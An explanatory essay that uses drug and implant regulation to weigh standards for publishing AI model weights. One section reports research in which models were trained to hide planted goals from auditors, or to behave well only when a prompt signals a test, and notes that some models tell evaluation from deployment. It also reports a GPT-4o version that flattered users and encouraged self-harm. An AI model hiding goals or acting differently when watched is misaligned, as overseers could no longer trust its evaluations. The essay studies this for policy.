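# Drug approval, device approval and software certification as models for releasing AI model weights

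## What does it mean to approve a product whose safety cannot be proved?

Under approval regulation, a firm must test its product, and a regulator can refuse the product's release based on the results. The best-known example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. Regulators of medical implants and aircraft software use their own versions of this system. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) traces a series of proposals to extend approval regulation to the most capable AI models, including one that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, made at a US congressional hearing in 2023.

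No regulator in these fields receives proof that a product is safe. Such proof would require a firm to establish a safety negative, a claim that some harm or flaw is absent, such as "this drug never causes liver failure". One patient whose liver fails because of the drug refutes that claim, but no number of healthy patients establishes it, since the next patient may be the exception. The antibiotic Trovan had a latent flaw, a defect that is present at release but appears only rarely, late or under particular conditions.

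Pfizer's drug Trovan won FDA approval in 1997 and went on sale in February 1998. About 7,000 patients had taken it in trials and, according to FDA's *Public Health Advisory* (1999), doctors had reported no liver failure among them. By June 1999 some 2.5 million people had taken it, and the agency knew of 14 cases of acute liver failure strongly linked to the drug. Four of those patients needed a transplant, and one of the four died. Five others died of liver-related illness.

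This doesn't mean that anyone ran the trials badly. Fourteen cases in 2.5 million is about one in 180,000, and at that rate a group of 7,000 patients has roughly a 4% chance of containing even one case. (Doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true rate was probably higher. If it was ten times higher, trials of that size would still miss it about two times in three.)

### How much a clean record proves

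A trial without a single bad event does rule something out, and the amount is easy to work out. Suppose that every patient runs the same risk *p* of the event. The chance that one patient escapes it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* patients escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the true risk, the less likely a spotless trial becomes. The useful number is the largest risk that a spotless trial leaves reasonably open, where "reasonably" by convention means that a trial would still come out spotless 5% of the time:

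(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, if *n* independent trials show no event, the event's rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. It criticised surgeons who reported series of keyhole operations with no disasters and concluded that the technique was safe. For published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel, the paper calculated that the risk could still be as high as 4 in 1,000 operations in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

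By the rule of three, a 3,000-patient trial with no cases of a given harm still leaves open a risk of up to 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. Among 2.5 million users, a risk that high would mean 2,500 cases. FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009) puts the rate of death or transplant at one in 10,000 or lower for most of the drugs that left the market because of liver damage, while a typical application covers 1,000 to 3,000 people. A drug with a risk of one in 10,000 would cause no cases in a 3,000-patient trial about 74% of the time. The firm would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

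The figure of 3/*n* is an upper bound on the risk, but it is easy to misread as a forecast. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson point out that the most likely risk is much closer to zero, and they propose 2/(5*n*) as a single best estimate, or one in 7,500 for 3,000 patients. They reject zero as an estimate because it would be inaccurate and of no use to decision makers.

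The arithmetic also assumes independent events with two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook. Trials are not independent if they share something that affects the result. For example, 3,000 patients who all took pills from one factory batch reveal little about a fault that varies between batches. For the probability to stay constant, the trials must, among other things, match the conditions of later use. The risk from Trovan appeared to rise substantially after two weeks of treatment, so a trial of ten-day courses would have set an upper limit on the risk of ten-day courses but not of longer ones. The observer also has to recognise a failure when it happens, or a count of zero may only mean that nobody noticed. Tests of AI models may well break all of these assumptions.

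### What regulators can do after approval

Approvers can accept such wide gaps partly because approval isn't their last decision. Carpenter and Ezell separate what a regulator does before and after authorising a product, and note that the power to remove a product from the market makes the original approval "reversible at least in fact". Trials and laboratory tests come before authorisation, and the back-end remedies of monitoring, warnings, repair, recall and liability come after it. Monitoring here mostly means postmarket surveillance, the collection of evidence about a product's harms after it goes on sale. A recall withdraws the product from sale and, where possible, retrieves or disables the units already sold.

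In Trovan's case several of these worked, at least in part. Reports of liver reactions began reaching the FDA after the launch. In July 1998 the agency and Pfizer added information about liver toxicity to the package insert. In June 1999 Pfizer agreed to supply only hospitals and nursing homes, and prepared to tell other pharmacies how to return their stock. LiverTox, a US government reference on drugs and the liver, lists the drug as withdrawn that year. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Trovafloxacin Public Health Advisory* estimated US use at about 300,000 prescriptions a month. If each prescription was for a different patient, another month of unrestricted sale would have meant one or two more liver failures at the reported rate.

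None of this helped the patients whose livers had already failed. A remedy applied after approval can limit how many people a mistaken approval harms, but only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with the product and can still reach the product. For AI models, whether anyone can still reach the product depends on how the developer releases it.

### Hosted models and open weights

An AI model consists mainly of its weights (or parameters), the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. A developer can offer a hosted model, keeping the weights on servers it controls and letting customers send requests to them. It can then change or end access at any time. In an open-weight release, the developer instead publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and change the model.

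*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies the decentralisation of power and support for safety research as benefits of open-weight releases. Advanced open-weight models are also capable. The same document places them only several months behind the best proprietary models, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the lag at about a year.

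Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference between hosted and open-weight models with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights. It could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would keep working, and people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Anyone with a copy can also switch off the filters that came with it, or retrain it to remove its safeguards.

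### Why nobody can certify that a model has no hidden goal

Unlike drugs, AI models can have hidden goals, a kind of latent flaw. A hidden goal is an aim that a model pursues in some circumstances but does not reveal when examined. For example, a model might give sound advice on almost everything but slant its answers when the interests of one government are at stake. Under the no-hidden-goals standard, someone must show that a model has no hidden goals before its developer releases it. The claim that a model has no hidden goals is a safety negative, like "this drug never causes liver failure".

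In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well current methods find such flaws by planting the flaws themselves, so that they knew the right answers. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them further not to disclose the behaviour when questioned. An automated AI investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model with various tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

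The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% using the best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied passages of text for the target model to continue. Even with that tool, it failed in 42% of runs, although every model had a hidden behaviour to find. An auditor who finds no hidden behaviour has therefore learned rather little about whether one exists.

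The 58% is probably higher than a real auditor would achieve with the same model, because the investigator knew that someone had planted a behaviour. But the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might do better. Success also varied widely with how the target models were trained. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs when the targets had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared when they had learned it from example conversations and had then gone through the tougher of two kinds of training against disclosure.

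Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did not solve the problem. They helped with some of the easier targets but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. One of them, which pushed the model's internal state toward honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a formal reason why more questioning may not help either. One model might behave well everywhere, while another behaves well when its input carries signs of a test and differently when it doesn't. Any finite set of tests that carry these signs will produce the same distribution of results for both models, so no rule based only on the results can tell them apart. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to diverge when the prompt signalled one only implicitly.

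This result applies only to models that respond to signs of being tested, and it would not apply to tests that no model could distinguish from ordinary use. Such models already exist, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the international report, which states that some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. Santos-Grueiro still sees a use for behavioural tests, which can expose violations and establish limits on behaviour under the conditions tested. Certifying that a hidden goal is absent would take some other kind of evidence, presumably from inside the model, and the inspection tools in *AuditBench* are far from providing it. Better tools may come, but for now no developer can meet the no-hidden-goals standard, even if its model has no hidden goal.

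### Is it inconsistent to demand more of an AI release?

The FDA approved Trovan without proof that it never caused liver failure, and no trial could have supplied such proof. The same is true of every other medicine on sale, and society accepts this. A regulator who forbids a developer to publish weights until somebody shows that the model has no hidden goal therefore demands a kind of proof that no drug company has ever had to provide. Under the same rule, the FDA could not approve any medicine. On this argument, anyone who insists on that standard for AI should explain why AI is different or accept the kind of evidence that is good enough elsewhere.

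The natural explanation is that published model weights cannot be recalled. The FDA could accept a clean record in 7,000 patients because doctors would report any harm the record had missed, and the agency could then restrict the drug. A developer who learns that its published model has a hidden goal can warn people, but it cannot take the model back.

The strength of this explanation depends partly on how much regulators rely on recall in the fields that have it. A surgeon cannot easily remove an implant, and nobody can retrieve a living organism once it has spread, yet regulators approve both. The explanation also depends on whether another safeguard could replace recall once the weights are public. And recall may not be the most important difference. Carpenter and Ezell emphasize that drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for and how to measure them, which is much less true of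 AI. If that is the real objection, it applies to hosted models as well, and the inconsistency argument needs a different reply. But if recall is what allows society to accept products without proof that they are safe, does its absence justify a stricter standard for publishing weights than for selling a drug, and how much stricter?

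## How do drug regulators approve medicines whose rare harms are still unknown?

The maker of a new medicine tests it on animals and then on people. Every drug under study in the United States must have Investigational New Drug status, so the FDA knows about the human trials while they are running. Carpenter and Ezell describe the usual sequence, in which phase I trials look for basic toxicity in people who don't have the disease, and phase II and III trials examine safety and benefit in people who do. Phase II trials are generally smaller and help to choose the dose, while phase III trials supply most of the evidence for approval. The company then sends the regulator a new drug application, an enormous file of trial results and manufacturing data, which the regulator uses to decide whether to allow the drug on sale.

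US law requires evidence that a drug works, which according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* has traditionally meant at least two adequate and well-controlled trials. The law also requires the company to show that the drug is safe, which the FDA takes to mean that its benefits outweigh its known risks for the people who will take it. The FDA can therefore approve a treatment for advanced cancer even if it damages some patients' hearts, but would reject a headache tablet with the same side effect.

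The approvals of 2008 give an idea of how much known risk the test allows. In *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (2013), Moore and Furberg examined the 20 therapeutic drugs that the FDA approved that year. In animals, six had caused cancer and 14 had caused birth defects. The FDA put boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, on five of the 20 and required risk management plans for eight.

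Regulators have agreed on roughly how many patients should take a drug before approval, and for how long, because they cannot weigh harms that have not yet appeared. They accept that some harms will emerge only later.

### How many patients take a drug before approval

The agreed numbers are in a guideline known as ICH E1, after the International Conference on Harmonisation, at which regulators and drug companies from the European Union, Japan and the United States settled common rules. It covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that don't threaten life, such as arthritis. As published in FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety for Drugs* (1995), the guideline sets these expectations:

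- About 1,500 people should take the drug in total, including those who take it only briefly.
- Between 300 and 600 should take it for six months, at the doses that doctors will prescribe.
- At least 100 should take it for a year.

Trials of this size should give a good picture of reactions that affect about one patient in 100 within three months. The guideline explicitly does not require companies to characterise reactions that affect fewer than one in 1,000.

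The requirement for a full year of treatment is the weakest of these. If none of the 100 patients has a serious reaction, the guideline concludes that the true rate over a year is probably no more than 3%, which is the rule of three with *n* = 100. A drug that seriously harmed 2% of patients over a year would still have about a 13% chance of seriously harming none of the 100. The guideline justifies the small number partly by stating that most reactions first appear within a few months, though it acknowledges that information on timing is incomplete.

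The guideline calls for larger or longer trials when animal studies or related drugs suggest a delayed harm, and says they may also be needed when the drug's benefit is small. It allows fewer patients when the disease is uncommon. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients, and the stated reason was that Japanese companies had to monitor their drugs after launch. Regulators rarely say so explicitly that they will accept less evidence before approval in return for more afterwards.

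For some drugs the evidence is much thinner. Moore and Furberg found that companies had tested the standard-review drugs of 2008 for efficacy in a median of 580 patients taking the drug. For the eight drugs that received expedited review, the median was 104. (These figures leave out patients who took the drug in other kinds of trial, so they understate the total number exposed.)

### What trials of this size miss

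A reaction that affects one user in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing among 3,000 trial patients. The chance rises to about 86% in a programme of 1,500 patients, the size expected under the ICH E1 guideline. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will have the reaction.

Even the remaining 26% overstates the chance that a 3,000-patient trial gives a useful warning, because in most of those trials only one patient would have the reaction. The investigators would then have to decide whether the drug caused one illness among people who were already ill, and they might reasonably conclude that it didn't. Much larger trials would help, but they would delay drugs that patients need.

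Trials can also miss harms that aren't rare. If a drug causes an illness that many patients would get anyway, it is hard to tell whether the trial has more cases than it would have had without the drug. Suppose 8 in every 1,000 patients have a heart attack or stroke each year without the drug, and 15 do with it. The extra risk is 7 in 1,000 a year, far above the guideline's threshold for a rare event. But a one-year trial with 1,000 patients on the drug and 1,000 on a placebo would expect 15 cases in the drug group and 8 in the placebo group, and a harmless drug would do at least that badly about one time in ten. These rates are close to the real ones for the painkiller Vioxx.

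### How the FDA looks for harm after approval

The oldest method is to collect reports. A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a drug caused an illness can tell the FDA or the manufacturer, which has to pass such reports on. For years the reports went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). In March 2026 the agency began to replace FAERS and its other databases with a single one, the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System. The FDA said that it receives about 6 million reports a year across all the products it regulates, and that it would now publish reports in real time instead of every quarter.

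Staff search the reports for reactions that appear with one drug more often than expected. Pink Sheet's *Postmarketing Safety* describes draft practices under which they do this every week for a new kind of drug's first three years on the market. The method works best when the illness is otherwise rare and follows soon after the first doses, as with Trovan and acute liver failure. A doctor who sees a previously healthy liver fail within weeks of a new prescription has good reason to suspect the drug.

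A doctor whose 68-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller and probably won't file a report. Reports also don't show how many people took the drug, so fifty reports could mean a dangerous drug with few users or a fairly safe one with many. Sales figures help, but they can't fully establish how often the drug causes harm, because doctors report only some of the cases they see. Publishing reports faster helps outsiders examine them but doesn't supply the missing ones.

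The FDA launched Sentinel in 2008 to fill some of these gaps. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* traces it to a 2007 law, the FDA Amendments Act, which Congress passed after the Vioxx affair. Insurers and health systems already record which drugs their patients received and which illnesses they later had. Sentinel's partners keep such records in a common format, run the FDA's queries on their own computers and send back the results. This lets the agency compare heart attack rates among users of two drugs without waiting for a doctor to suspect a problem.

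But somebody usually has to think of a question before searching the records for an answer. Patients who take one drug may also differ from those who take another in ways that the records don't capture, such as smoking or diet, so the drugs may not be the cause of a difference in heart attack rates. And Americans often change insurers, which makes it hard to connect a prescription with an illness ten years later.

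### Studies that companies promise to finish later

A randomised trial avoids the problem of comparing unlike patients, so the FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company runs more studies. Before 2007 it could only ask for these studies (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*). In 2008, MM+M reported that, by the agency's own count, companies had not begun 911 of the studies then pending (*71% of promised postmarketing commitments aren't started*). A 2007 law allowed the FDA to require studies and to fine companies that neglected them.

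The 20 drugs Moore and Furberg studied were approved in 2008 and were among the first to reach the market under the new law. The FDA asked for 85 further studies covering 19 of them, according to Healio's *Expedited FDA reviews examined in new study* (2013). By 2013 companies had fulfilled 26 of these commitments and submitted results for another eight. The other 51 were still outstanding after about five years, though some may have had later deadlines. Meanwhile, doctors were prescribing the drugs without those results, and five of the drugs had received a new or expanded boxed warning.

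More recent figures look better. RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* reports that 70% of open required studies (1,147 of 1,636) and 80% of open voluntary ones were on schedule in the 2024 fiscal year. "On schedule" means that the company has not missed a date in the original plan. A study that hasn't started can therefore count as on schedule, so the figures are a poor guide to how soon results will be available.

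Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug company has a strong incentive to behave well in front of the FDA, because much of its profit will come from drugs the agency has yet to approve. That incentive probably explains much of the voluntary cooperation, but it evidently wasn't enough to get most of the 2008 studies finished within five years.

### Restricting a drug or taking it off the market

If a harm turns up, the mildest response is a new warning on the label. The FDA can go further and restrict who supplies the drug and who receives it, as it did when it limited Trovan to hospitals and nursing homes. It placed more elaborate restrictions on thalidomide, which had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. The FDA approved the drug in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, under a programme that required doctors and pharmacies to register and women who could conceive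 to take pregnancy tests.

Restricted distribution lets patients keep access to a useful drug, but it depends on knowing what the harm is and who is at risk, so it can't prevent harms that nobody has discovered. It also relies on doctors, pharmacists and patients to follow the rules every time. Studies of milder measures, such as leaflets for patients and letters to doctors, have mostly found that they teach people little about the risks.

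Withdrawal is the last resort. The FDA can revoke an approval, normally after offering the company a hearing, but companies usually stop selling the drug themselves once the evidence of harm is strong enough, because they want to stay on good terms with the agency and fear lawsuits. Pharmacies then return their stock. Most drugs leave the body within days or weeks, so exposure ends soon after the supply stops.

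The main difficulty with withdrawing a drug is deciding when there is enough evidence to do it. A mistaken withdrawal takes a good drug from people who need it, but waiting for more evidence leaves patients taking a drug that may be harming them.

### How often approved drugs turn out to have unknown harms

Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 to see how often safety problems emerged later. By February 2017, after a median follow-up of 11.7 years, they had found 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings and 59 FDA safety communications (Healio, 2017). These affected 71 of the products, or 32%.

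The median time from approval to a product's first event was 4.2 years, and for a quarter of the affected products it was six years or more. The researchers linked these delays to the limits of the original trials. They noted, in comments reported by the medical news service MDedge, that most pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

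The figures count safety problems that the FDA discovered and acted on, so they don't show that a third of new drugs are dangerous. A boxed warning can concern a small risk that patients sensibly accept, and only about 1% of the products left the market for safety reasons. The figures also miss harms that nobody has noticed.

Longer follow-up reveals more harms. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings in that research came within seven years of launch.

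The powers that Congress granted in 2007 did not clearly lead the FDA to act sooner. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), extended the count to 560 products approved from 2001 to 2019. By the end of 2024, the FDA had taken safety actions on 130 of them (23%). It acted within five years on 20.7% of the products approved before the law took effect and on 14.4% of those approved after it. After adjusting for drug type, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in the time to the first action.

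One sign of improvement was that the median delay fell from 3.1 years to 1.8 among products on which the FDA acted within five years. But the overall result is hard to interpret, because fewer early actions could mean either that newer drugs are safer or that the agency is missing more of their harms.

Drugs that reach the market quickly seem to need safety actions sooner. Among the more recent approvals that Doernberg and colleagues examined, drugs with the FDA's "breakthrough therapy" designation for promising drugs reached their first safety action in about a tenth of the time that others did, after adjustment. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that received early approval between 2011 and 2020. The FDA took later safety action on 36 of them, after a median of 2.2 years, and two left the market for safety reasons.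 The count of 36 is high partly because it includes ordinary new warnings as well as boxed ones. For people with advanced cancer, earlier access may well be worth the extra uncertainty.

### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) belonged to a new class of arthritis drugs that caused less stomach bleeding than older ones. The FDA gave it a six-month priority review. Kweder, an FDA official, told the Senate in 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken Vioxx in the original trials and that the data had shown no increased risk of heart attack or stroke. Those 5,000 patients were more than three times the number in the ICH E1 guideline. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, and it was later withdrawn (Kay, 2004, *The Vioxx scandal*).

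The first warning came within about a year. In a trial called VIGOR, patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx, at a high dose, or naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx caused fewer than half as many stomach and bowel problems. But according to GPnotebook's *VIGOR study*, patients on Vioxx had 1.67 serious blood-clot events, such as heart attacks, per 100 patient-years, against 0.70 for those on naproxen. (One patient-year is one patient followed for one year.)

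The trial had no placebo group, so its result was less clear at the time than it looks now. Vioxx might have been causing heart attacks, naproxen might have been preventing them, or the difference might have been chance (Drazen, 2005). Five years before the trial, ICH E1 had pointed out that comparing a drug with another active drug does not directly show how often an event would occur without treatment.

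Other evidence didn't settle the question either. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, note that pooled data from other trials had shown no significant difference between Vioxx and either placebo or painkillers other than naproxen. Among studies based on patient records, some found no effect, some found one only at high doses, and others pointed to a possible risk at ordinary doses. A system like Sentinel might therefore not have settled the question by itself.

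The answer came from APPROVe, a trial that Bresalier and colleagues had designed to find out whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. They assigned 1,287 patients to Vioxx and 1,299 to a placebo for three years, and an outside committee checked each possible clot without knowing which treatment the patient had received. The main results were:

| | Vioxx | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a confirmed clot event | 46 | 26 |
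| Patient-years of follow-up | 3,059 | 3,327 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |

Vioxx had nearly doubled the risk (relative risk 1.92, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11), although ten patients died in each group. The investigators stopped the trial two months early, on 30 September 2004, and Merck withdrew the drug the same day. This was five years and four months after approval and more than four years after the VIGOR results.

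Americans had filled 106.7 million prescriptions by then, according to HealthDay's *Study Blames Vioxx for Up to 140,000 Cases of Heart Disease*. If each covered a month, that is about 8.9 million patient-years. APPROVe's excess of 0.72 events per 100 patient-years would imply roughly 64,000 extra clot events in the United States. David Graham of the FDA, working from patient records, estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. Both figures are rough extrapolations. APPROVe excluded anyone who had suffered a heart attack in the previous year, so an estimate based on its rates may well be too low for ordinary patients.

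In 2005 the investigators reported that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months of treatment, which would have meant that short courses were fairly safe. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), found instead that the relative risk had not changed much over time. Its data fitted an early rise that lasted for a year after patients stopped taking the drug. A pooled analysis of Merck's trials, as summarized by the American Academy of Family Physicians, also found that trial length had no significant effect on the risk. If the later account is right, short trials missed the harm mainly because they contained too few events, and some patients remained at higher risk even after the drug was withdrawn.

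### Diethylstilbestrol

A long enough trial eventually revealed Vioxx's harm, but diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, harmed people who had never taken it. The FDA first approved DES in 1941, and from 1947 companies could sell it in the United States to prevent miscarriage. A controlled trial at the University of Chicago found in 1953 that it didn't prevent miscarriage, but doctors kept prescribing it to pregnant women for almost two more decades.

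In 1971 three Boston doctors, Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer, described eight young women with a vaginal cancer rarely seen at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken the drug DES during the pregnancy, compared with none of the 32 mothers in a control group. That year the FDA advised doctors against using DES in pregnancy, about 24 years after it went on sale for that purpose. Later research put the risk of this cancer at about one in 1,000 for daughters exposed before birth.

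The doctors found the connection because the cancer was so unusual. If DES had instead caused a modest increase in breast cancer at age 60, they would probably have had no reason to ask what a patient's mother had taken.

The modern system would quite possibly have stopped DES, but because it did not work rather than because its delayed harm was found. Since 1962 US law has required evidence that a drug works, and DES failed to prevent miscarriages, so even a small risk would have outweighed its benefit. A version that worked could have passed. A trial in 3,000 pregnant women would have produced about 1,500 daughters and perhaps one or two cancers, which would have appeared 15 to 20 years later. The longest treatment period in ICH E1 is 12 months, and enrolling more patients does not make up for stopping the follow-up too soon.

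Ending DES prescriptions protected children who were not yet conceived. For daughters already exposed to the drug, doctors could only offer regular examinations in the hope of finding any cancer early.

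## How do device regulators deal with implants that cannot easily be removed?

Implants are harder to take back than drugs, which usually leave the body within weeks after a patient stops taking them. Removing a faulty artificial hip requires surgery, which may be riskier than leaving it in place. Regulators still approve implants, so implants are a good test of the argument that society accepts products without proof of safety because it can take them back.

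### The two main routes to the US market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives tongue depressors as an example of class I, powered wheelchairs of class II and implantable pacemakers of class III. Most class I devices need no formal testing. Class II devices usually go through 510(k) clearance, while class III devices should go through premarket approval.

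To get premarket approval, a manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, which normally requires a clinical trial. These trials are often weaker than drug trials. Dubin and colleagues cite research on heart devices in which only 27% of the supporting studies were randomised and 14% were blinded in any way. Blinding is difficult because it is hard to hide from surgeons which implant they are putting in. Premarket approval also gives the manufacturer some protection against lawsuits.

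For 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer only has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Laboratory tests and a technical description are often enough. From 2008 to 2017, the FDA cleared an average of 2,825 devices a year this way and gave premarket approval to an average of 31.

US law treats permanence as a reason to require more evidence. Implants belong in class III by default, according to Hall (2011), a law professor who testified to the Senate, unless the FDA decides that the 510(k) route provides enough assurance for that type of product. But the FDA did not always apply the stricter review meant for class III devices. When Congress set up the system in 1976, it temporarily let some of them use 510(k) clearance. In 1990 it told the FDA to plan an end to this exception, but the FDA still hadn't finished in December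 2012. Between 2003 and 2007, the FDA cleared 228 submissions for class III devices through 510(k), according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of research on US and European regulation.

### Which route the recalled devices had taken

Zuckerman and colleagues (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered most serious, meaning that the fault could cause death or serious health problems. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) had come through premarket approval, and eight had been exempt from review. Thirteen of the 80 cleared devices were in class III and so, in principle, should have gone through premarket approval, the stricter route. Zuckerman and colleagues concluded that the system needed reform.

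The National Center for Health Research's *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls* records the FDA's reply that 80 recalls were few compared with the more than 19,000 devices it had cleared in the same period, or about one in 240. Hall similarly calculated that about 99.55% of 510(k) submissions had not led to a recall of the most serious kind. He also judged that fewer than 9% of these recalls involved a medical risk that a clinical trial might have discovered, since most arose from faults in design, manufacturing and quality control. Hall disclosed that he advised a coalition with an interest in 510(k) clearance and ran a small device company, but the count of recalls doesn't depend on his judgement.

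The 71% figure is misleading without the number of devices that took each route. Dubin and colleagues followed every device cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017 until the end of 2019:

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices recalled | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a recall of the most serious kind | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

Devices with premarket approval were therefore more likely to face a recall. The stricter route handles the riskiest products, and the FDA watches them more closely afterwards, so the higher recall rate doesn't show that clinical trials make devices more dangerous. Learning whether trials prevent recalls would require comparing similar devices that took different routes, which neither study did.

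Both sides also counted products, though the number of patients affected is probably more important. A recall of a rarely used catheter counts the same as a recall of an artificial hip that surgeons have put into tens of thousands of people. A low recall rate is some reassurance about a typical device, but it is little guide to how much harm the worst ones do.

### The DePuy ASR hip

DePuy's ASR XL was an artificial hip with a metal ball that turned in a metal cup. Australian surgeons began using it in 2004. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013, *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*). In September 2008, Australia's national joint registry reported that an unusually high proportion of patients needed a second operation, known as a revision.

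de Steiger, Hang and colleagues (2011) later analysed the registry's 4,406 ASR XL operations. They estimated that 9.3% of the hips needed revision within five years, compared with 3.4% of other conventional hips. British figures were worse. DePuy cited a five-year rate of about 13%, and the BMJ later reported that 29% of British patients who had received an ASR total hip six years earlier had since had it replaced.

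This harm was much more common than Trovan's liver failures, so a trial of ordinary size could have found it. At the Australian rates, 1,000 patients with an ASR XL would need about 93 revisions in five years, against 34 among 1,000 patients with other hips. Five years is a long time to delay a product, but a trial might have given a warning sooner. Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted in RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), note that the high revision rate was evident in the Australian data after nine months.

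According to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, manufacturers later examined more than 2,000 failed metal-on-metal hips of various makes and found more wear than laboratory tests had predicted before clearance. The tests had not reproduced the most demanding conditions inside a patient, and the agency has since helped to develop harsher tests.

DePuy withdrew the ASR XL from Australia in 2009, citing declining demand, and recalled both it and a related ASR hip worldwide in August 2010. According to MedCity News (2010), the company said that earlier evaluations had shown the ASR performing in line with similar devices. But de Steiger and colleagues found that the ASR XL needed significantly more revisions than other conventional metal-on-metal hips.

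For patients who already had the hip, "recall" mostly meant check-ups. DePuy Orthopaedics recommended yearly monitoring even for people without symptoms, and promised to pay for visits, tests and revision operations connected with the recall. One hospital had put 1,036 ASR hips into 887 patients. *Femoral diameter and stem type are independent risk factors for ARMD* describes the hospital's screening programme for those with the XL version, who received a physical examination, X-rays, further scans and a blood test for metal.

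Removing every ASR hip would have been a mistake, because most were working and repeat operations are dangerous. Redberg, a cardiologist, told UCSF that these operations can leave patients dependent on walkers or wheelchairs and can be fatal. Monitoring lets a surgeon operate only on patients whose hips are failing, but it isn't fully reliable. The FDA found that some patients had high levels of metal in their blood but no symptoms, while others had low levels and were harmed.

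The FDA responded slowly. In May 2011 it ordered the five companies then selling metal-on-metal total hips in the United States to study their patients and failed implants, and some of these studies were still unfinished in December 2018. It didn't require premarket approval for such hips until 2016, 40 years after Congress created that process. No metal-on-metal total hip is now approved for sale in the United States.

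### The Sprint Fidelis heart lead

Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads were thin wires that connected an implanted defibrillator to the heart. If a lead fractured, the defibrillator might give unnecessary shocks or fail to work when needed. Medtronic stopped selling the leads in October 2007, told doctors to stop implanting them and asked for unused ones back. By then surgeons had implanted about 268,000, including 172,000 in the United States. The FDA classified Medtronic's action as a recall and told patients that a recalled implant does not always have to be removed.

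Medtronic's *Urgent Medical Device Information*, a letter to doctors, reported 665 confirmed fractures in returned leads and five deaths in which a fracture might have played a part, or one death per 54,000 implants. Medtronic estimated that removing a lead carried a 1.4% to 7.3% risk of a major complication, meaning heart surgery or death. At those rates, removing all 268,000 leads would have caused about 3,750 to 19,600 major complications.

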